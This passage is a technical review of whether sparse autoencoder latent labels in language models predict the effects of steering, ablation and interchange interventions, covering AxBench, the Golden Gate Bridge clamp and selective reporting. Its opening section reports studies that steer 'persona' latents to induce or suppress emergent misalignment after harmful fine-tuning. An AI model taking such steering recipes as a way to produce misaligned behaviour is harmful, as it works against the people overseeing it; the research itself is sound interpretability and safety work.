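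Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They chose 126 latents mainly by their labels, and 25 of them induced misalignment when turned up. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training. When turning up a latent produces more of a behaviour than the behaviour's natural cause does, the result is a poor guide to how much the latent normally contributes.

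The labels did carry information. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random latents from the same pool of latents whose activity had changed most because of the harmful training. At the steering strengths that worked best while keeping answers coherent, the random latents made an average of at most 0.2% of answers misaligned, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by label.

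However, a latent's success at inducing misalignment didn't predict its success at suppressing it. The strongest inducing latent in Gemma 2 9B, labelled "prescriptive gender morality", produced 35% misalignment, but subtracting it failed to re-align the trained models across the medical, legal and security versions of the training. Qwen's strongest latent, "Machiavellian strategist", also failed. Subtracting another Gemma 2 latent, "megalomaniacal declarations", reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three versions. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when a latent induces misalignment by the same mechanism that drives it in the trained model. If so, the two latents that failed could produce misalignment, but the trained models were relying on something else.

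Suppressing a behaviour by steering a latent does not by itself show that the latent caused it. Turning *up* a latent labelled "polite uncertainty markers" reduced misalignment in the medically trained Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25%, about as well as subtracting the megalomania latent. The uncertainty latent's activity was presumably not the cause of the misalignment, although a lack of it may have contributed. Steering can suppress a behaviour by strengthening something incompatible with it, and an ablation would at least rule out that kind of push.

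### Values taken from another prompt

Ablation removes a latent without specifying what the model should do instead. An interchange does specify this, by giving the latent the value it took on a second prompt, whose activity is x₂:

x′ = x + (fⱼ(x₂) − fⱼ(x)) dⱼ

A single pair of prompts can test both necessity and sufficiency, using values the model itself produces. Copying the latent's value from the second prompt into the first tests necessity, and is the same as ablation if the latent is off on the second prompt. Copying the first prompt's value into the second tests sufficiency. Che and Li tested abstention this way and found strong evidence of sufficiency but little evidence of necessity.

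Interchange also allows a more demanding prediction than ablation does. Ablating the latents for Kobe Bryant can show that the answer "Sacramento" becomes less likely. If the labels are right, replacing those latents with the ones active on the name of a player from another state should make the model answer with that state's capital.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) ran tests of this kind on GPT-2 Small, using the same sort of Mary-and-John sentences as in their work on the idle path. Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved, so they could build a reference dictionary by hand, with one direction for each value of three attributes: the name the model should give, the repeated name, and the order of the two.

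They first tested sufficiency and necessity separately for each SAE as a whole. Let a be the activity at one of these heads and â its reconstruction. For sufficiency, they passed on only â and checked whether the model could still do the task. This differs from the sufficiency of a clamp, since it asks whether the SAE has captured enough for the model to work normally. For necessity, they passed on

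mean(â) + (a − â)

which replaces the reconstruction with its average over all the sentences but keeps the reconstruction error. If the SAE has captured what the model needs, this should do as much damage as replacing the entire activity with its average. The reference dictionary did well on both tests. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did significantly worse, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse still.

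The researchers next tried to change one attribute of a sentence, such as the name the model should predict. They removed some latents that were active on the original sentence and added some that were active on a counterfactual sentence, using their values from that sentence. A greedy search chose the latents that brought the model's activity closest to its activity on the counterfactual sentence. The researchers counted an edit as successful if the model then predicted the same word as when they copied over the entire activity from the counterfactual sentence.

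With the reference dictionary, swapping one direction for another worked more than 80% of the time. Using up to six latents, the SAEs trained on the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to be given. The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more latents, and edits that large sometimes replaced almost everything in the reconstruction. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task with random, frozen directions. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, and SAEs later trained more carefully for the task came close to the reference dictionary.

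The results for labels were more encouraging. Makelov and colleagues scored how well simple descriptions, such as a particular name in a particular position, matched the sentences on which each latent was active. In the SAEs trained on the task, keeping only the latents with good descriptions often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. These tests kept or removed the latents as a group, so they don't confirm each description separately.

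Interchange can still put the model in an unnatural state. Each latent has a value that the model has produced, but the model may never produce one prompt's bridge latent together with everything else from another prompt. Makelov and colleagues' earlier example of the idle path involved this kind of copying.

### Reading a null result and a positive one

If ablating the bridge latent leaves the model talking about the bridge as before, the label could still be right. Another latent may be enough to produce the behaviour by itself, as in the toy model with two redundant latents, or the concept may be spread over several. Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" latent in their smallest SAE corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. After one of the eleven is ablated, the other ten may still produce most of the behaviour. Similarly, suppressing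 the three Qwen latents produced invented codes in recipes only when the researchers suppressed all three together.

Some of the concept may also lie in the reconstruction error, which ablation leaves in place. In one case that Makelov and colleagues found, an SAE missed information the model used, so ablating any single latent could not have revealed its importance. One attention head carried both the repeated name and the other name, and removing either changed the output by a similar amount. Their SAEs consistently learned latents for individual names in one role but few for the other, apparently because the second signal was slightly weaker.

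Even a latent with the right direction may have too low a value. The penalty that keeps most latents at zero also shrinks the ones that remain, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge of their own SAEs. When Bal re-optimised the values in a toy SAE trained with this penalty, they rose by 22.5% on average. If a latent's true contribution is 1.225 times its recorded value, setting the recorded value to zero leaves 18% of the contribution (0.225 / 1.225) in place.

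Even if ablating the bridge latent stops the model from naming the bridge, the latent might represent San Francisco, landmarks in general, or the expectation that a place name comes next. The trivia latents in the Kobe Bryant experiments likely represent this kind of expectation, since removing them weakened the correct answer although their labels had nothing to do with California. Ablation also removes part of any other signal whose direction overlaps with the latent's. It may leave a combination of activations that ordinary text never produces, because the bridge latent is set to zero while everything else about the bridge is still represented. Ablating other latents with equally large contributions on the same prompt would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in general. Questions that share the subject but need a different answer, like the one about the Lakers'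 rivals, help to distinguish between the remaining labels.

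## How often do labels predict effects when many latents are tested?

Individual cases like the bridge latent and the three Qwen latents can't establish how often a label predicts what its latent does. In October 2024, five months after the bridge demonstration, Anthropic published a broader test of 29 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet with labels about social bias or political ideology. Researchers steered the model with each latent while it answered multiple-choice questions.

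Anthropic tried nine steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell least between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. If these factors are multiples of the natural maximum, as in the original paper, that range reaches five times the natural maximum, and the Golden Gate Bridge clamp, at 10×, was outside it.

The table shows some of the changes Anthropic found as it raised the steering factor within the safe range. The bias scores come from BBQ, a set of questions that measures nine kinds of social bias.

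| Label of the latent | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
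| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration answers | −25% |

The anti-abortion latent had the effect its label predicts, but it also changed answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration latent did. In May, Templeton and colleagues had written that they saw no evidence of effects diverging from activation patterns. Anthropic now had such evidence, and concluded that a latent's effect on the output is not guaranteed to match the contexts that activate it.

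That doesn't make the anti-abortion label wrong. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in political writing, and a broader label such as "socially conservative positions" would have predicted both results. In a small preliminary comparison, Anthropic also found that written instructions had side effects on these topics comparable to those of steering. Part of the spillover may therefore come from how the model associates opinions, rather than from the method used to influence it.

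Another weakness is that the two "awareness" labels don't predict the direction of an effect. Anthropic suggests that the gender latent raised bias scores because the model overemphasised gender, and that the discrimination latent reduced anti-immigration answers because the model recognised them as discriminatory. Both explanations are plausible, but either latent could have moved the scores the other way and still seemed to fit its label. Anthropic acknowledges that its automatic labels capture a topic and not necessarily a direction.

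### Labels tested on random samples

Anthropic chose its 29 latents by topic from a dictionary of millions. To find out how well labels predict effects in general, researchers need to test latents drawn at random.

The first large check of automatic labels concerned single neurons. GPT-4 had labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 with the best-scoring labels. In the test sentences, the neurons activated on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their labels, and only half of the words and phrases that activated the neurons fitted the labels. The paper also used interchange interventions on tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is", and found no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concepts to the output. These results are a poor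 guide to how well labels fit latents, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a problem that SAEs are meant to solve.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, ran a larger test on 9,600 latents, drawing 40 at random from each layer of several SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small. They clamped each latent while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then repeated this with two other random latents. They adjusted the clamping strengths so that all three latents shifted the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount. A language model was then given the first latent's label and the three sets of text, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

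This is a better control than comparing steered text with ordinary text because it tests whether the label distinguishes this latent's effect from those of other interventions with a similar overall impact. The researchers compared the usual labels, written from the texts that activate a latent most, with labels written from the latent's effects. One way to find these effects is to multiply the latent's direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Another is to clamp the latent and record which tokens' scores change most.

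Labels written from a latent's effects usually predicted the steered text better than labels written from its activations, often by wide margins, but they were worse at predicting what activates the latent. Labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall. On the steered-text test, scores reached about 66% for residual-stream latents and 45% to 50% for MLP latents.

Those scores include lucky guesses. If the judge recognises the effect for a share k of the latents and guesses on the rest, its score is

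p = k + (1 − k)/3

A score of 0.66 then gives k = 0.49, and scores of 0.45 to 0.50 give k = 0.18 to 0.25. So even with some of the best labels, the judge recognised the effect of about half the latents in the residual stream and a quarter or fewer in the MLP layers. The labels of the other latents aren't necessarily wrong, because each text was at most 25 tokens long, some pushes may have been too weak, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy.

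When a label is written from a latent's effects, its success at predicting them is weaker evidence that the latent responds to and promotes the same concept, because the labeller has already seen which tokens the latent promotes. Such a label may still be more useful for steering the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested that connection in the other direction, on 1,850 latents that had never activated on the text used to label them. They used the tokens each latent promotes to write prompts that might activate it. In the residual stream, 62% of the latents activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% in the MLP layers. This suggests that a latent's effect often contains information about what it responds to, but the test was lenient. Each latent was tried on 1,600 prompts, and most of the latents that activated did so on a single token after the start-of-text marker. Only 12% of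 them responded to a sentence written from the description.

### Responses and effects that differ for good reason

The label for what a latent responds to and the label for what it promotes can differ and both be correct. One latent that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe activates on text about competition in business and promotes words about war, which makes sense in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher who labelled the latent "business competition" and clamped it might get text about battles and record a failure, even though the latent may have a sensible effect in ordinary text.

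To see how common such cases are, the researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents. In 41 cases the labels were similar. In 23 the effect was a more general version of the concept that activated the latent, and in another 23 the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. They compared only labels that had passed the tests on activations and on steered text, so unrelated pairs may well be more common among latents in general.

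Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked for the same difference with a simpler measure. They drew 100 latents at random from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total, and used the output matrix to list the 20 tokens that each latent's direction promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much a large push along its direction raises the probability of a token from the list after the words "In my experience,".

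Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in late layers tended to show the reverse. In the middle layers, both scores were low. Arad and colleagues conclude that a latent's activations are a poor predictor of whether it will be good for steering.

The result is limited evidence against labels, because neither score involves a written label and both depend on the same list of tokens. A latent that activates on "San" and promotes "Francisco" would have an input score of zero, even though it is easy to describe correctly. A latent that passes information to a later layer for further processing could score low on both.

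One of the paper's examples of failed steering fits its latent's apparent label. The latent activates on the word "primary", and pushing it strongly made the model write "school" over and over. That doesn't help steer a model towards the concept of primacy, but we would expect it if later layers use the latent as a sign that the current word is "primary". Similarly, pushing a latent for "contact" made the model write about lenses. To judge whether a label predicts an effect, we first have to decide whether it describes the current word, the next word or the topic of the text, and short labels rarely make this clear.

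### Steering tests measure more than labels

Several studies measure how well latents steer a model rather than whether their labels are right. In an early example, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts. SAE latents did worse than directions computed from the model's own output vocabulary, and all the interventions tended to damage the text more than a written instruction did. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAEs' weakness partly to errors in their labels. But vocabulary directions had an advantage on this task because they need no labels and correspond directly to the words that the test counts.

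The best-known comparison is Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. It uses 500 automatic labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the user's instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is zero, the overall score is also zero. In one example from *Steering LLMs?*, a model steered with a "China" latent was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended the sights of Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, so its overall score was 0 even though the label correctly predicted the effect of steering.

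AxBench also tests how well each method detects a concept in text. The measure is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
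| SAE latent that carries the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The detection score of 0.695 suggests that many of the automatic labels describe their latents' responses poorly. Wu and colleagues accept this and attribute the SAEs' low steering scores partly to the labels. The last row suggests that poor labels aren't the whole explanation. When the researchers used labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse. The gap between detection and steering is even clearer for the linear probe, which detects concepts almost perfectly but is nearly useless for steering.

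Choosing latents by their effect raises steering scores. Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B, and without selection the average score was 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Dropping latents with low output scores raised the averages to 0.546 and 0.470, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times as high. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare these results with the published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The rest of that gain came from differences between their run and the published one, possibly in the choice of instructions or in the judge's ratings. Since the same latents and labels can score more than twice as high when other researchers repeat the test, small differences between steering scores mean little.

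### Evidence that good labels do predict effects

*Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench published in May 2026, found much better results after changing how latents get their labels. It used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. It measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, discarded latents with very low output scores, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and then clamped these latents in Gemma 2 9B.

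For several forums, the steered answers scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, did in AxBench, but below written prompts. On the concept rating alone, the part that depends on the label, latents scored nearly as well as prompts. A random sample of 100 latents with their original automatic labels did about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement came from the choice of latents and labels, not from a more generous test.

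The most important result for labels is that steering got only modestly worse without the output score, the only selection step that uses an intervention. The remaining steps match latents to tags purely by their activity, so the effect was predicted from the response alone. Latents chosen this way also steered better than random ones when both kept their original automatic labels, which suggests that latents that respond cleanly to a recognisable topic tend to have a matching effect.

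The researchers tuned some of the selection settings on steering results at layer 32, so the results at layer 17, which they kept out of the tuning, are a fairer test. They also couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method. Because they kept only the best matches, their results show that good labels can predict effects, but not how many latents have labels that good.

The reply also found that the benchmark's judge marked some successes as failures. With a latent labelled "ornithology", the model began a history of Walt Disney by describing him as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird", and the judge gave this 0 for the presence of the concept. A "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, which also got 0. So did a "cavalry" latent that made the model turn a chicken into a horse, though a strict judge might reasonably disagree about that label. The reply doesn't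 estimate how common these mistakes are. In a small trial, students rated some answers higher than the automatic judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured some methods over others.

Because of these errors, low benchmark scores understate how often latents have the effects their labels predict. But the reply overstates its case when it treats successful steering as reassurance that a label is the "ground truth", because its clamps test only the effect claim, at strengths chosen to get the best ratings.

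### SAEs with clearer latents steer slightly better

If labels generally predicted effects, SAEs whose latents are easier to label should also be better for steering. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity for each of three models. They scored interpretability by having a language model label latents and measuring how well it could then predict which new texts would activate them. Their measure of utility was AxBench's steering score, averaged over 100 latents per SAE.

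The two rankings of SAEs had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). This is the share of SAE pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54), where about 50 latents are active per token. It was slightly negative among SAEs with 520 or more active latents, but with only 15 SAEs at each sparsity level, the negative values could easily be due to chance. The comparison is between SAEs, so it can't establish whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. One group of latents could raise an SAE's average on one score while a different group raises its average on the other.

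Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation vanishes once they select the latents that change the model's predictions most. This is weaker evidence against labels than it may seem, because the correlation of about −0.07 is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score afterwards. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE is better both before and after, yet its gain is 100% and the first one's is 200%. So more interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection, even if interpretability is unrelated to the gain.

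### The same latent in different contexts

So far, each test has assumed that a latent has one effect to predict. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, checked this by ablating the same latent in many contexts. They worked with three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and recorded how each ablation changed the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary. These changes form a list of numbers, Δ, for each context. If a latent always has the same kind of effect, the lists should point in the same direction, so the researchers averaged the cosine between them over all pairs of contexts:

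C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all i ≠ k

A value near 1 means the ablation always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, even if the size of the effect varies.

The researchers first tested latents that are active when the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt, applies a rule it has just read, or does similar tasks. Of 239 such cases, only three had effects along one shared direction. They then tested latents involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 (0.2%) had effects along one shared direction. Another 19% had effects that varied in some simpler, partly predictable way, usually along several directions.

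If a latent helps the model copy words from the prompt, a correct label would predict different effects in different prompts. Ablating the latent should make "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another, so the cosine similarity between the two effects could be close to zero. A latent that always promoted the same word would be a poor candidate for a copying mechanism. Low similarity is harder to explain for latents related to facts, since one might expect a "France" latent to have much the same effect everywhere, although removing it could make another country's name more likely in one sentence and a different language more likely in another.

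A single successful clamp is therefore weak evidence of what the latent will do in another context, and a label that names only a topic can't be used to predict it. But the study covers one layer of one small model, and latents that the researchers selected for particular tasks.

Hoang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a model uses such latents. They chose latents only for being active on at least 90% of a task's examples, across most versions of the prompt, and then ablated them together. In one task, the model has to give the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words. Ablating nine latents from one SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other latents with similar levels of activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 such sets. The targeted ablations did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although sometimes by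 only a few percentage points. Activity on a task thus predicted which groups of latents the model needed for it, even though the effects of single latents varied from prompt to prompt.

### The share of correct labels in a whole dictionary

None of these studies estimates what share of the labels in a whole dictionary are correct. They use different methods to choose latents and different criteria for a good result.

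| Study | Latents | What a good result requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29, chosen by topic | Answers move as the label suggests |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 9,600, at random | A judge can match the label to the steered text |
| Arad and colleagues | 6,800, at random | Activating or promoted tokens match a list, with no written label |
| Wu and colleagues | 500 sampled labels per layer | The answer contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction |
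| *Steering LLMs?* | Up to 50 best matches per forum | The same as for AxBench, and the concept rating alone |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 from each of 90 SAEs | SAEs with predictable activations steer better |
| Hoang and colleagues | Chosen for particular tasks | Ablation has a consistent effect across contexts |

The three-way choice used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues comes closest to such an estimate because it combines a random sample with written labels and a control for the strength of the push. But the figure of about one half for the residual stream is only a rough guide, because it depends on an assumption about how the judge guesses and applies to labels that already include information about effects. It also concerns what happens under a clamp, so the share of latents that the model uses in the way their labels describe could be higher or lower. The starting probability of 0.5 in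 the earlier calculation remains a guess for a typical latent with an automatic label.

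## How does reporting mainly successes change the evidence?

Studies that draw latents at random can estimate how often labels predict the effects of clamping, but famous demonstrations can't because researchers selected them. Readers of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper see the clamp that made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but they don't know how many clamps did nothing or produced something unrelated to the label. Selective reporting can make labels look more reliable in general than they are and can exaggerate the support for a single label.

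### Where selection can enter

Anyone who demonstrates a clamp has to make at least six choices. The table sets out what Templeton and colleagues report about each.

| Choice | In the Claude 3 Sonnet paper |
|---|---|
| Latent | They picked the four introductory latents for their straightforward interpretations |
| Prompt | One of the code results depends on the details of the prompt |
| Layer | They used only the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts |
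| Strength | They typically tried −10 to 10 times the maximum, and show different multiples for different latents |
| Sample | They usually print one clamped output for each prompt and strength |
| Reading of the output | They judged for themselves whether the output fitted the label |

The layer is the least worrying of these choices, because they fixed it before training the SAEs. They had many more options when choosing a latent. Their three SAEs had about 39 million latents in total, of which roughly 15 million activated at least once on a sample of ten million tokens.

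Templeton and colleagues write that their four introductory latents are not meant to be representative and are there only to show that interpretable latents exist. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and found that a model could predict activations from labels much better for the latents than for the neurons. But that comparison tests what latents respond to, and the paper has no matching test in which they clamped randomly chosen latents.

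Even for a single latent, trying five prompts at four strengths, with three samples of each, gives 60 outputs. Looking through them isn't dishonest, since finding a strength that works is a normal part of getting an experiment to run. Templeton and colleagues warn that the code-rewriting result is delicate, but they don't say how many other prompts they tried.

### The best of ten attempts

With the success rates assumed earlier, 90% for a right label and 20% for a wrong one, a single success favours the label by 4.5 to 1, provided that the reader would also have heard about a failure. Suppose instead that researchers make n attempts on one latent, varying the prompt or the strength, and publish only the best output. They will have a success to publish unless every attempt fails:

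P(success to show | right) = 1 − 0.1ⁿ

P(success to show | wrong) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

With ten attempts, the probability of at least one success is almost exactly 1 if the label is right and 1 − 0.107 = 0.893 if it is wrong, so the published success favours the label by only about 1.1 to 1. The last column below starts from a probability of 0.5 that the label is right.

| Attempts made | Success to show if right | Success to show if wrong | Ratio | Probability that the label is right |
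|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

The published output could be the same in every row, so a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts has to average over the possibilities. If one attempt and ten attempts seem equally likely, the ratio is (0.9 + 1) / (0.2 + 0.893), or about 1.7.

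Stating the number of attempts solves this. Suppose the researchers stop at their first success and report that it came on attempt n. The reader then knows that the first n − 1 attempts failed, and each failure is eight times as likely if the label is wrong (0.8 against 0.1). The ratio becomes

4.5 × (1/8)ⁿ⁻¹

A success on the first attempt still favours the label by 4.5 to 1. If the first success comes on the second attempt, the ratio is 0.56, which is slight evidence against the label, and if it comes on the third, the ratio is 0.07. If the researchers make all ten attempts even after a success, they also need to report how many succeeded. Six successes out of ten favour the label by about 2 to 1, while five count against it by about 18 to 1.

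These figures assume that attempts on the same latent are independent, which is not true in practice. If the attempts were instead perfectly correlated, a latent would succeed on all of them or fail on all of them. Ten attempts would then provide the same evidence as one, and picking the best output would not weaken it. Real cases presumably fall between these extremes, so 1.1 to 1 is close to the worst case for these success rates.

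A selected success is also stronger evidence when the label makes a narrow prediction. Suppose that clamping a wrongly labelled latent would make the model answer 3 to the multiplication problem only 1% of the time. One unselected success would then favour the "addition" label by 90 to 1, and the best result from ten attempts would still favour it by about 10 to 1. The addition result is therefore fairly convincing even if we don't know how many attempts were made. The number of attempts matters much more for the "transit infrastructure" label, because a mention of any bridge, train or tunnel would have fitted it.

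### Choosing among latents

Leaving out other latents, unlike leaving out other attempts on the same latent, doesn't weaken the case for the latent shown. Suppose researchers clamp many latents once each, half of them correctly labelled, and publish one of the successes. On the same assumptions, 82% of the successes come from correctly labelled latents, however many failures the researchers leave out. But a reader who sees only successes can't tell that the overall success rate would be 55%.

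The case for the published latent does depend on the pool it came from. If only 5% of the labels in the pool were right, the share of successes with a correct label would be

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.19

so about four in five successes would involve a wrong label. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on publication bias and AI-generated research, cites a well-known argument of this kind by John Ioannidis. He argued in 2005 that many published findings will be false, given plausible assumptions about prior odds, statistical power and researchers' flexibility. Choosing latents with clear labels before clamping them, as Templeton and colleagues did for their introduction, probably improves the odds for those latents. It also makes them a poorer guide to the rest of the dictionary.

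In a large enough pool of latents, even rare accidents will produce many examples. If clamping a wrongly labelled latent looked convincing only once in 10,000 tries, clamping 15 million such latents would yield about 1,500 convincing demonstrations. Neuroscientists made a similar point by scanning a dead salmon. They found apparent brain activity because they had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

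*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than the salmon study's, which a standard statistical correction could fix. For many common questions about a model, more than one explanation fits the record of its computation. This applies to clamps too. A full count of attempts would restore the ratio of 4.5, but that ratio depends on the guess that wrong labels succeed only 20% of the time.

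### Casper's criticism and the replies

The best-known complaint about selection in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared on the day of its release. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Stephen Casper called the paper's experiments brilliant but wrote that Anthropic was still presenting "streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". A streetlight demo shows a method on a task that someone chose because the method could do it.

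Casper had published ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier, and judged that it fulfilled three of them. He gave it credit for a proof of concept on a useful kind of task, but not for finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as other methods can. He also objected to broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". A handful of good examples makes that sentence true, but many readers will take it to describe latents in general.

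The paper scored −0.74 under his rule, which awards 1 − p for each fulfilled prediction and −p for each missed one, where p is the probability he had given it. The total equals the number of fulfilled predictions minus the sum of his probabilities, so he had expected 3.74 successes and counted three. Because the shortfall was less than one prediction and he did the grading himself, the score only weakly supports his complaint, which rests mainly on the kind of evidence the paper offers.

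One commenter on Casper's post thought the criticism was too strong, because it was important to learn whether the technique would work on large models at all. People could reasonably have expected it to get worse with size. Another pointed out that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests, but not the scaling experiment. Another defence was that striking examples build excitement about interpretability research.

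The reply about scale correctly describes the paper's aim. Nobody had extracted latents from a commercial model of this kind and shown them in such detail. A few good examples are enough to show that this can be done, but not how often it works. The reply also doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that steering is compelling evidence of how the model uses its latents.

Generating excitement is a weaker reason to report mainly successes. Another commenter preferred less excitement, because people who overrate a field are less able to use it to look for subtle and dangerous failures. Striking examples may well attract researchers, and Golden Gate Claude probably prompted some of the later tests of SAEs. That is a reason to publish the examples, but they could have appeared alongside a count of the attempts.

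Casper and a commenter each suggested an experiment with less room for selection. Casper would have started with a list of edits that other researchers had already drawn up, tried to make them with SAEs, and compared the results with those of other methods. The commenter suggested clamping the sycophancy latents and measuring the effect on existing sycophancy benchmarks. In both cases, the experimenter can't choose the prompts after seeing what works. Anthropic later tested 29 latents on published questions about bias, which partly limited selection in the same way, and published the mixed results.

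### Whether the claim could have failed

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made a more general version of this criticism before anyone applied SAEs to large language models. They argue that interpretability researchers too often assume that a few examples faithfully represent the phenomenon they illustrate. Judging examples by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can lead people to see what they expect, as in a Rorschach test. They advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, and to "question their 'wow'".

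One of their case studies is saliency maps, pictures meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. The maps often look sensible, with a cat's ears highlighted in a picture of a cat. But Adebayo and colleagues found that when they replaced the network's weights with random ones, many of the methods produced almost the same maps. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, gave similar pictures. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they described the network.

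Another case is a now-famous neuron that tracks sentiment, which researchers at OpenAI reported in 2017. Other researchers later ablated it and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, so the network didn't depend on the neuron even though its activity fitted the label.

Leavitt and Morcos also show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function" is very weak, because nobody can say what would refute it. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can be refuted, but finding such neurons rarely shows whether the network needs them. Better hypotheses predict the result of an intervention. The best also predict the size of the effect and are stated alongside a rival explanation that predicts a different result.

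Clamping does fairly well by this standard. Their example of a stronger hypothesis is that changing the representation in one dimension should change the output in another, and they praise a study that controlled windows and people in generated images by manipulating groups of units. Clamping tests the same kind of prediction. But researchers rarely specify before a demonstration which outputs, on which prompts and at which strengths, would count against the label. Without such a rule, researchers can always treat a failed attempt as a reason to try another prompt.

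In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement about more recent work. They think causal methods come closer to the standard than heatmaps did, but steering with SAEs still falls short because the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs. This inconsistency makes reporting mainly successes especially harmful. If a clamp worked on every prompt or on none, one example would represent the rest.

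In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for tests that could have refuted the causal claims in ten interpretability papers, including the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. They found none that met their criteria, though three papers had a partial check. They chose the ten papers deliberately and one person did the coding, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field.

Their coding also seems harsh on Templeton and colleagues, who checked whether the code error latent responds to a misspelling in ordinary English. It does not, but it could have, so the paper contains at least one real attempt to refute a label, although the attempt tested what the latent responds to rather than the effect of clamping it.

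### Failures that researchers published

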